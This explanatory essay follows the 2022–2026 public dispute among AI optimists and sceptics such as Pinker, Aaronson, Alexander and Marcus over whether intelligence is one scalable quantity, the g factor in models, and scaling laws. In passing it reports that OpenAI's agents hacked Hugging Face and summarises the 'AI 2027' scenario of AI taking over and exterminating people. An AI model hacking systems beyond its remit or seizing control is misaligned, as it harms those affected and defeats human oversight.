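# Points of disagreement between AI optimists and sceptics on progress, the scaling of intelligence and legibility

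## The people, the terms and the history of the dispute

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) for a general audience disagree about whether intelligence is something a machine can simply have more of, whether the recent rapid progress will continue, how quickly AI will change work and daily life, and whether anyone can follow how the most advanced systems reach their answers. Versions of this argument are as old as computing. The current version dates from about 2022, when programs that write fluent prose had become good enough to alarm some readers but still made mistakes that a small child would not. Much of it has taken place in blogs, newsletters, podcasts and magazine essays, among a fairly small group of people who often answer one another by name.

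### Language models, training and scaling

Most of the dispute concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine what it does. Training means finding good values for the parameters. The training program feeds the network text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token. A probability of one half gives an error of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives an error of about 4.6. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process with more text.

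Most of the early exchanges were about GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. A rule of thumb in the field is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so training GPT-3 took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³, operations. People in the field call this computation, or often just "compute", and it explains why the industry needs so many chips and so much electricity.

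A model trained only to predict text will continue whatever text it receives. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) observed that both sides agreed that GPT-3 was a text-prediction engine and would go along with any absurd premise. Developers now train their models further by rewarding answers that human raters prefer and, increasingly, answers to mathematical and programming problems that a computer can check. Most leading models also write a chain of thought, a working-out in text, before they answer. Many act as agents, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. A description that was fair to GPT-3 in 2022 therefore leaves out much of how developers make a model in 2026, and people disagree about whether the omissions matter.

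Scaling means making a model better by using more parameters, more text or more computation. The extra computation was first used in training and later also while the model answers, for instance by letting it write a longer chain of thought. Researchers have found that prediction error falls quite smoothly as parameters, text and training computation increase. The formulas they fit to this pattern, called scaling laws, predict the error but do not, on their own, predict which tasks the model will be able to do.

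### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. Most people who use the term mean a system that can do more or less the whole range of intellectual work that humans do, not just one task such as playing chess. This vagueness allows statements like "Welcome to the AGI era", which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Stefan Bauschard (2026) pointed out the next morning, in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, that Brockman had named an era without declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. Bauschard himself called Astra "proto-AGI" because it showed a major advance in computer use and rapid learning but no robust human-level ability across the full range of real life. Partly to avoid such disputes, some writers use a stricter term, strong AGI, for AI that can do virtually everything top humans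 can do, including learning and adapting, but faster and cheaper.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, uses "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. Not everyone accepts that such terms refer to anything. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks "general intelligence" in a machine is an empty notion. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Arthur Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term, the latest in a series of replacements that began when "AI" no longer sounded grand enough.

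### What AI can do in December 2026

In September 2026 an OpenAI model, building on work by human mathematicians, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in the version that allows an outside force to act on the fluid. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, says the proof took months of joint work. Researchers also track the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the software tasks that the best models complete half the time. Williams says it has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four since 2024. AI abilities are very uneven, and robots in particular lag behind. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*,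 still unloads his own dishwasher, though he does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

### Two questions behind one word

"Optimist" is an awkward label in this dispute because it conflates how fast AI will advance with whether that would be good. An optimist about progress expects AI abilities to keep rising fast, and may welcome or dread the result. A sceptic doubts that present methods will soon yield general or superhuman intelligence, or that the effects will be sudden. Sceptics also range from untroubled to very worried.

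Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, is an optimist in this sense, but he is also afraid of AI. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, just as GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and expects the series to pass human intelligence at some point. According to *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which links to the posts, he has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds similar views. He was the lead author of "AI 2027", which Alexander coauthored. It describes a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and, in one of its two endings, exterminate almost everyone.

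Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also expects rapid progress, but he has written at length about the good it could do. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" suggested that powerful AI might fit fifty to a hundred years of biological and medical progress into five or ten. He is therefore the usual example of a hopeful optimist, though the label fits him less well since he called on the industry in 2026 to "pace the frontier". Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, takes this to mean coordinating to slow AI progress. Alexander also notes that the heads of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, which is some evidence against the popular theory that the warnings are a sales technique.

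Aaronson's view has changed the most. In 2022 he treated superintelligence as an open engineering question. In September 2026 he wrote that the Singularity, the long-predicted moment when machine intelligence begins to escape human control and comprehension, "*has already started*" and is merely "wildly unevenly distributed". He takes no pleasure in this and wonders what his children could usefully learn.

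Among the sceptics, Pinker doubts that the idea of superintelligence is coherent. He also regards most stories of human extinction by AI as preposterous, a view he repeats in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). But in his 2022 exchange with Aaronson he named mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people by their data, and deception as dangers, and proposed tackling each with its own remedies, as societies do with fires and drownings. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton University, expect AI to matter a great deal but to spread over decades, as electricity did. Williams counts Pinker and Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, meaning people who accept that AI's abilities are rising rapidly but doubt the claims about speed and scale that optimists base on that fact.

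Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of language models, expects little of the technology but wants strong controls on it. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he wrote that the trouble with current models is that they are "too unreliable", not that they are too smart. He thinks extinction is improbable but a dystopia is likely, and wants companies to stop building, or at least deploying, systems they cannot make trustworthy. But he opposed a law proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, arguing in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that it went too far. He repeated his call for a government AI agency and allowed that a temporary pause might be necessary, even one lasting years.

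Yann LeCun and François Chollet are sceptical of language models but not of AI. LeCun left Meta and now builds "world models" at his company, AMI Labs. These systems are meant to learn how the physical world behaves and predict how an action will affect it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Cristian Dina, 2026) reports that he regards language models as a dead end. Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize competition, has said that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Keumars Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents the remark as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models. The remark also assumes that AGI is achievable.

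LeCun and Marcus hold opposite views on how dangerous AI is. LeCun told Emily Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that public warnings from Amodei and from OpenAI's Sam Altman are "incredibly destructive", and he called Amodei deluded. In 2018 LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom are deeply worried about AI. Evidently, neither expertise in the field nor an opinion of language models determines how dangerous someone thinks AI is. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was, by Aaronson's account, more struck by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, but also terrified of what its successors would become.

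Any one piece of evidence can therefore settle only part of the dispute. Proof that models are improving quickly would count against LeCun's view, but it would not show whether Amodei's hopes or Alexander's fears are justified. Marcus sees evidence that models remain unreliable as a reason for more regulation, while someone else might find it reassuring.

### The exchanges, 2022 to 2026

The exchange between Alexander and Marcus began with simple questions that OpenAI's models got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected these questions. In June 2022 Alexander argued on his blog that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Marcus replied in his newsletter, Alexander answered him, and both made predictions about what AI would be able to do by 2030. Aaronson was struck that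 the probabilities they gave differed much less than their rhetoric.

An email discussion that included Aaronson, Pinker, Davis and Hofstadter accompanied the public posts. Pinker wrote up his thoughts as an essay and asked whether either of the two Scotts would publish it. Aaronson published it on his blog with his own response and a rejoinder from Pinker. In his response, Aaronson mentioned that he was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. By then the subject had shifted from the failings of GPT-3 to whether general intelligence is a coherent idea. The two men debated the question again the following month, which prompted a blog post of 23 July, *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022).

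In June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Chollet, who was launching the ARC Prize with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop. The prize offered more than a million dollars for work on visual puzzles that Chollet had designed to reward reasoning about unfamiliar problems over memory. Patel took the side of scaling and pressed Chollet on whether bigger language models would simply solve the puzzles.

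The two documents that came to represent the opposing camps appeared within two weeks of each other in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published "AI 2027" through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to give a concrete account of how superintelligence might arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, as an alternative to both utopian and catastrophic visions. Neither document was a response to the other, but readers soon treated them as opposing positions. In November 2025, writers from both sides published a joint essay on what they had in common.

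The exchange of autumn 2026 was much worse-tempered, and it came at a tense time. In July OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote in a post read by millions that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Alexander had also grown frustrated with Pinker's posts on social media. On 20 September he challenged Pinker to a public debate and accused him of saying, or helping others to say, that people worried about AI were paranoid and deserved ridicule.

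Pinker declined six days later in the magazine *Quillette*, writing that formal debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He apologised for any inadvertent offence, denied having attacked Alexander personally, and invited him to respond to Pinker's arguments instead. Alexander did so at length on 6 October, beginning with a question that Pinker and Aaronson had left unsettled in 2022, whether it makes sense to treat intelligence as a quantity. He then turned to what he called impugning Pinker's honour, saying that he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. Pinker replied on 23 November in an article that *Quillette* estimates takes 52 minutes to read. In it he returns to his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, in which he expressed scepticism about AI doomsday scenarios before GPT-3 existed.

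## Is intelligence one quantity that can keep growing?

Pinker thinks people who predict superintelligence misunderstand what intelligence is, an objection that does not depend on how good any particular model is. In a passage of his September letter that Alexander quotes, he complains that they treat intelligence as a quantity of power that runs from animals through dull and smart humans to AI, and ends in omniscience. If Pinker is right, asking when AI will overtake human intelligence is a little like asking when vehicles will overtake animals, because neither question specifies which ability is being compared. If he is wrong, much of the remaining disagreement is about when AI will overtake humans.

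### Pinker's argument for many intelligences

Pinker gave his fullest argument in the essay that Aaronson published in June 2022. He begins by defining intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Using information means carrying out computations that reflect how the world works, including logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities.

Pinker's next premise is that applying this definition requires naming a goal and an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that is clever under professional rules may be poor under college rules. Goals themselves are neither intelligent nor unintelligent (Pinker credits the philosopher David Hume), so something outside the system has to supply them. Natural selection did this for humans, and engineers do it for machines. Finally,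 no physical system can foresee everything that will happen in its world. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will give us "just better and better gadgets". He sees no reason to care whether the best automated driver is also a good baby-sitter.

Pinker's argument is weak where it infers many intelligences from many goals. Andrew Gauthier, who commented on the post, thought that Pinker had confused a strategy with the system that produces it. A strategy may suit only one set of rules, but the same basketball player can work out a strategy for each set, and can also drive a car and empty a dishwasher. Pinker's definition allows one system to attain many goals in many environments, and to do so more successfully than another.

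Pinker also claimed that no logician had ever outlined what general intelligence would ideally consist of. But Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had published a definition in 2007, and Legg discussed the extrapolation of human intelligence in his 2008 doctoral thesis, as Aaronson noted in his July follow-up, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Legg and Hutter score an agent π as follows:

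Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Simple environments count for more, because adding ten bits to the description cuts the weight to about a thousandth. The formula does give "more intelligent" a meaning across all tasks, but nobody can compute K in general, and its value depends on the choice of programming language. Someone who cares more about baby-sitting than about simple environments could also choose different weights and rank two agents the other way round, so Pinker's question "at what?" still applies to the choice of weights.

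Some sceptics go further and cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. For example, if the task is to guess the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, and every string is equally likely, every guesser will be right half the time on average. One commenter on the July post cited these theorems alongside the work of Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. But the theorems apply only if every possible problem gets the same weight. The actual world has a lot of structure, and a system that is good at finding structure will do well at many tasks.

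### An Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence and offered an example instead. He imagined a computer simulating Albert Einstein's brain, neuron by neuron, at a thousand times its natural speed, starting with the physics that Einstein knew in 1904. The decade between special and general relativity would take less than four days. After a year, the computer would have had whatever thoughts Einstein might have had in a thousand years at his best. Aaronson added simulations of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker, all equally fast and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He thought the original humans would soon have little intellectual work left except understanding and carrying out the simulations' ideas.

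Aaronson's example requires only one contestable assumption, that thinking is a kind of computation, which he took Pinker to share. If that assumption is true, at least one possible machine would deserve the name "superintelligence", and whether anyone can build one becomes an engineering question. Aaronson does not expect anyone to build AI the way the example describes.

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing Einstein's wrong-headedness about quantum physics and his claim in the early 1950s that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. Pinker would not consider a machine superintelligent for producing such pronouncements in seconds. This description of Einstein is fair, but it does little to weaken Aaronson's example. Mateus Araújo, another commenter, accused Pinker of moving the goalposts, since nobody had required a superintelligence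 to be right about everything. Araújo would be satisfied if it produced both theories of relativity in a few hours. Aaronson's simulation also included other people, whose blind spots would differ from Einstein's.

A more technical reply was that a constant speed-up hardly helps with an exponential search. If a theory is a string of *n* bits, there are 2ⁿ candidates. For a machine that tries them one by one, a thousandfold speed-up (roughly 2¹⁰) allows it to search theories only about ten bits longer in the same time. With 200-bit theories, the search would outlast the universe at either speed. Pinker concluded that progress depends on searching the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to be, and that this takes quality of intelligence as well as speed.

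The exponential argument's arithmetic is right, but it fails as an answer to the thought experiment because it relies on what Aaronson called a "switcheroo". His simulated Einstein starts with the real Einstein's skill at finding shortcuts and is then sped up. The real Einstein reached general relativity in about ten years with an ordinary human brain, so he cannot have been trying theories one at a time. At a thousand times the speed, the same work would take less than four days.

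Ernest Davis put the same worry to better use by imagining a sped-up version of a mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms. The likely result is thousands of mediocre papers. Davis doubted that Einstein was a thousand times more intelligent than this man, or would even have scored higher on an IQ test, so whatever made Einstein exceptional was probably not speed. He accepted that a fast Einstein might produce the papers of 1905 in a day and general relativity within a week, but he saw no way to know how much more would follow. Einstein's later career gives this some support, since he spent decades looking for an alternative to quantum mechanics without success. Aaronson granted that a thousand years might add little to what Einstein achieved, but he considered that a radical position rather than a default. Nobody, including Davis and Aaronson, has evidence about what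 Einstein would have achieved with that much time.

Pinker's best reply was that scientists have to wait for particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, which take time however fast anyone thinks. He was right that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science by as much. If a fraction *w* of a project consists of waiting, and the rest goes a thousand times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*)/1000). It goes about twice as fast if half the original time was spent waiting, about ten times as fast if a tenth was, and about 91 times as fast if a hundredth was.

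How much this matters depends on the subject, since clinical trials involve a lot of waiting and mathematics involves almost none. Even in physics, the data sometimes arrive long before the idea. Araújo pointed out that Newtonian mechanics and classical electromagnetism, the theoretical basis for special relativity, were in place by 1862, 43 years before Einstein's paper. A fast enough thinker could have saved most of those years without any new experiments. The physicist David Deutsch disagrees with Pinker about much else but agrees with him about experiments. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch calls runaway self-improvement one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario, because better hardware requires experiments too.

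### Superpowers and universal machines

In July 2022 Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He argued that anyone can list X-ray vision, flight and super-strength, and would recognise Superman, but that no single physiology produces all these powers and taking more steroids won't lead to them. Machines can fly or see through flesh, he said, but each kind works on its own principles. Aaronson answered that Pinker had changed his claim. A perpetual-motion machine, unlike a square circle, is a coherent idea, even though physics rules it out. If Pinker would recognise a superintelligence, then the idea was coherent, and the question was whether physics allowed it.

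Aaronson's proposed standard was something that exceeds von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. He saw no reason to think that humans are near the limit. The width of the birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head, the body can supply the brain with only limited energy, and our ancestors gained no advantage from a talent for algebraic number theory. These are good reasons to expect that better minds are possible, but they don't show how hard such minds would be to design.

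Pinker argued that the word referred to no single phenomenon and was a projection of "our own unconstrained imagination". Aaronson asked him to imagine a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about the digital computer. The sceptic would ask why one device should play music, order food, keep a calendar and do difficult sums, as if a single superpower lay behind all of them. The sceptic would have been right that each job was hard, but wrong to think the combination absurd.

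Computers can do all these things because they are universal: with enough time and memory, one machine can run any program that another can. In the conversation with Walker, Deutsch argues from this that some program must exist that does whatever a human mind does. Pinker accepts the theory but points out that someone still has to find the program and supply the knowledge, and that specialised machines are usually more efficient. He thinks nobody should hope that ChatGPT will eventually drive. Deutsch responds with the example of his washing machine. Its manufacturer once needed a purpose-built circuit but now buys a cheap general-purpose chip and programs it to wash clothes, though Pinker would still advise against using that chip for video games.

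Deutsch's argument shows that a general program is possible, but not that anyone will want one. The market for language models has so far supported Deutsch over Pinker, who in 2022 expected separate gadgets for separate jobs. The leading companies now sell a single model that translates, writes programs, drafts letters and proves theorems. They add specialised tools around it, as the washing-machine manufacturer adds a drum and a pump.

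### Alexander's simpler argument

In October 2026 Alexander tried to do without most of this philosophy. He says he needs only the common-sense observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and the expectation that later versions such as GPT-9 will continue the trend and eventually pass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but knows of no compelling reason for this to happen just below the human level.

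The comparison with GPT-3 is sound and does not require a scale. If one system does at least as well as another at every task, and better at some, it is more capable overall regardless of the weights that caused trouble for Legg and Hutter. GPT-3 could not reliably count trophies on a table, whereas a successor to GPT-6 solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It is hard to think of a useful task that GPT-3 would do better. Alexander can therefore reasonably answer Pinker's question "at what?" with "more or less everything".

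But models are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. So unlike "GPT-6 exceeds GPT-3", the claim that a model "exceeds human intelligence" depends on how much weight each task gets. Alexander could repair the argument by saying that models will eventually beat people at each task in turn. That claim is clear, but it is much larger than his opening sentence suggests.

Pinker still held the mechanism view in his November reply. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, gives him a point "for calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir", but deducts half a point because he took fifty pages to do so. The satirical Rand responds to Alexander's claim that the machine will be smarter than humans by asking, "Smarter at what?" Pinker had already used the elixir comparison in his 2022 essay, where he wrote that only someone who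 believed in an elixir would expect a good driver to be a good baby-sitter.

Someone who thinks of intelligence as a mechanism can accept that GPT-6 is better than GPT-3, but would not attribute the improvement to an increase in one quantity. Between the two, developers changed their training methods and gave the models tools, as well as adding computation. On this view, the version numbers label a series of engineering projects, and a forecast about GPT-9 is a bet that engineers will keep finding improvements. That may be a good bet, but it differs from assuming that more of the same substance will have more of the same effect.

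Alexander's argument does not require omniscience. A system could be better than the best humans at nearly everything and still be wrong about a great deal and need experiments. Pinker points out that knowledge comes from observation. This limits what such a system could do, but it does not stop the system from outdoing people, who have to make observations too.

### Ranks and amounts

Mike Brock's newsletter *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2 December 2026) makes a stricter version of the complaint in its title, using a test from the psychologist Joel Michell. Amounts of a true quantity, such as length or mass, can be both ordered and added together. For example, two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres. Michell accused psychologists of assigning numbers to mental attributes without first checking that those attributes had this structure.

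An IQ score gives a person's distance from the average of a reference group, which is set at 100. No score represents zero intelligence, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which ones can scratch others. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

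Alexander's argument still holds, because being better requires only a ranking. Other optimists make claims that require more than that. Brock quotes Altman's remark that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Suppose four successive models score 1, 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which keeps the models in the same order but makes steady progress look like accelerating progress. If we have only a ranking, there is no fact about which set of scores is correct. People who want to draw trend lines therefore do better with quantities that have real units, such as hours of human work or dollars per task.

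### What the g factor is

The best evidence for a single dimension of intelligence is g, the general factor in human test scores, which comes from Pinker's own field. After the June debate, the writer Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker had long defended g. She asked why, if g measures something real, it should stop making sense a little above the cleverest human, and Aaronson passed the question on.

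Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that children who did well on one kind of mental test usually did well on the others. The table gives invented scores for three AI models on three tests, with the general factor calculated in the last column.

| Model | Translation | Mathematics | Forecasting | General factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 20 | −1.15 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0.58 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 40 | 0.58 |

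To get the last column, one first puts the tests on a common footing by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The translation scores become −1, 0 and 1, and the forecasting scores become −1, 1 and 0. Next one calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates. Translation and forecasting correlate at 0.50, and each of them correlates with mathematics at 0.87. The final step is to find the weighted sum of the three tests that varies most from model to model. Here the weights are in the ratio 0.87 to 1 to 0.87. This sum is the first principal component, and it captures 2.5 of the 3 units of variance in the table, or 83 per cent. (Psychologists often use a related method, factor analysis, which sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test. The results are usually similar.)

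Models B and C have the same general factor, though C translates better and B forecasts better. Someone who saw only the last column could tell that both are better than A, but not which of the two to use for a particular job.

In large batteries of tests given to people, the general factor, g, usually accounts for about 40 to 50 per cent of the variance. Pinker does not dispute the statistics. In his answer to Constantin's question, he said that g describes differences among humans, within the narrow range that humans occupy, and is "completely irrelevant to AI". He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a powerful engine will often have a good sound system too, but the rating does not explain how engines work, and nobody could use it to design a supercar. He also noted that one can always extract a first component, and that even with three entirely unrelated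 tests it would account for a third of the variance. He added that if high scores on IQ tests were enough for superintelligence, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

The example of the digits is strong because a person who remembers long strings of digits is likely to be good at other things, while a program that does so may be good at nothing else. A test that is informative about one population can be useless for another, so we can find out whether g applies to machines only by testing machines. The commentator Richard Hanania, who discussed the matter with Pinker by email, suspects that years of arguing against poor objections to g had primed people to imagine a single linear scale that includes other species and even inanimate objects. This may explain why the idea appeals to people, but it isn't evidence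 for or against the idea.

### General factors in animals and AI models

Alexander cites research on rats, primates and birds to show that g is not unique to humans. In the primate study, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) counted published reports of five kinds of behaviour, including tool use, innovation and deception, across 62 species, and corrected for how much each species had been studied. A single component accounted for over 65 per cent of the variance between species, and it rose with brain volume. This is decent evidence that some primate species have more general ability than others.

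The bird evidence is weaker than Alexander suggests. Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species, including birds, but gave them only two tasks, both of self-control. In one, the animal had to reach food inside a transparent cylinder by going round to the open end instead of bumping into the front. Species with larger brains did better. Two tests of one ability cannot establish a general factor, so the study is consistent with the view that larger brains bring broader ability but gives it little support.

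For AI, Alexander relies mainly on the observation that the models best at translating are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in the additional skills. Formal studies support this. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found that the scores were all positively correlated, with a strong general factor. Models with more parameters scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) examined about a hundred public models and found that one component accounted for nearly four-fifths of the variance in their scores on standard benchmarks, considerably more than g usually accounts for in people.

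These numbers are less impressive than they would be in a study of humans. Many public models are modified copies of a few originals, so the 591 models are far from 591 independent cases. The samples also contain only language models. AlphaGo plays Go superbly but cannot answer a question about anything else, so the best answer to Pinker's 2022 question about its IQ is still that it does not have one. Including AlphaGo in the samples would have weakened the pattern.

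### What could cause a general factor

Test scores can produce a general factor even when there is no general ability behind them, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. For example, if each test draws on a random 500 of a thousand small, unrelated skills, any two tests will share about 250 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component will account for about 55 per cent of the variance, at least as much as in a typical human study, although none of the skills is general intelligence.

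An even more obvious explanation for AI models is that newer ones have had more computation and more data, and both help with nearly everything. Suppose that developers trained model A in the table with 10²² operations and models B and C with 10²⁴ each. The general factor then only separates A from B and C. Between B and C, which had the same computation, the better translator is the worse forecaster, so the factor that accounted for 83 per cent of the variance disappears when computation is held equal.

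Real data look somewhat like this. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, which one developer builds in much the same way at different sizes, the main component rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. But some families got more ability than others from the same computation, presumably because of better data or methods. Ilić and Gignac also concluded that size was only part of the explanation. So the general factor in AI models largely reflects computation, and partly the quality of training. Some shared ability may also underlie it, but correlations among finished models cannot establish that.

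Researchers could get better evidence by training two copies of a model identically, giving one extra practice in, say, programming, and testing whether it then outperformed the other at unrelated tasks such as interpreting contracts. Broad improvement would suggest that the tasks rely on some of the same mechanisms. Alexander's point about untrained skills is a rough version of this test and provides some evidence, but it is hard to be sure a skill is untrained when the training text includes millions of translations, sonnets and election forecasts.

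The optimists may not need a deeper cause. Pinker describes human g as a measure of processing efficiency, which depends on things like the amount of neural tissue and the speed of its signals. He has compared it to horsepower, meaning that horsepower does not explain how a car moves. That is true, but engineers greatly increased horsepower, and cars went faster. If adding computation improves performance on most intellectual tasks at once, that is enough for Alexander's forecast, whether or not psychologists would call the result intelligence.

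### Uneven ability

The strongest evidence for Pinker's view is how uneven AI's abilities remain. In the July exchange he chose driving as his example because it looks easy, with a simple goal, seemingly straightforward inputs and only three things for the driver to control. Yet huge investment had not produced a car that could replace human drivers, and the progress so far had come from engineering aimed at driving, not from "an AI with a high IQ". Aaronson thought the best prototypes were already close to human safety, at least within a well-mapped city. Even if he was right, they had reached that level through the kind of specialised engineering Pinker described. Since then language models have learned to help prove famous theorems, but this has not automatically led to robots that can reliably wash the dishes.

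This limits what we can learn from the general factor. It summarises how models differ from one another on written tests, and people cannot be placed on the same scale. The best models are far better than an average adult at mathematics but far worse at tidying a kitchen. Machines passed humans at remembering digits in the 1970s and at chess in 1997, but have yet to pass them at much of housework. These dates are decades apart, so nobody will be able to name a single day when AI became more intelligent than humans.

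The programs that won at digits and chess were gadgets in Pinker's sense, useless for anything else, but the models that now do well at mathematics also translate, write and program. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who commented on Aaronson's June post, suggested a way to discuss this change without treating intelligence as a quantity. He defined a "useful general intelligence" as a system that could work as an above-average employee in 80 per cent of professions, starting with those that people can do remotely. The percentage is debatable, but someone could check whether a system met it.

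Aaronson also granted, for the sake of argument, that AIs might only ever pursue narrow goals, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis or writing a hit romantic comedy. If, for every such goal, some AI could outperform the best humans given enough training data, he argued, people would still find themselves in "a giant AI-run preschool or retirement home", even without an all-purpose mind. Barak doubted that being outperformed at such tasks would trouble people so much. He observed that most people have never heard of the mathematician Terence Tao, and their self-worth does not depend on whether he is better than GPT-3 at proving theorems.

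## How far can the trends in AI ability be extended?

Alexander's forecast about GPT-9 extends a trend line that already runs through GPT-3 and GPT-6, and most forecasts by optimists also extend trend lines. Some extend scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to the resources its developer puts into it. Others extend charts of the tasks that models can complete. Sceptics reply that such lines always bend eventually. Nearly everyone accepts this, so the two sides disagree about when the lines will bend.

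### What a scaling law predicts

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They then fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the average prediction error per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite text. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Because the exponents α and β are small, the penalties shrink slowly as N and D grow.

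Chinchilla, the team's model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Its penalties for limited parameters and limited text are 0.08 and 0.16, which bring its total error to 1.94. Ten times the computation is enough to increase both parameters and tokens about 3.2 times.

| Computation (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |
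| 6 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the error by 0.07 and the next by 0.05. A drop of 0.07 raises the typical probability the model gives to the correct token from 14.4 to 15.5 per cent. This is a small gain per token for ten times the money, but the gains multiply over a passage, so the larger model would give a typical text of a thousand tokens a probability about 10³¹ times higher than the smaller one would.

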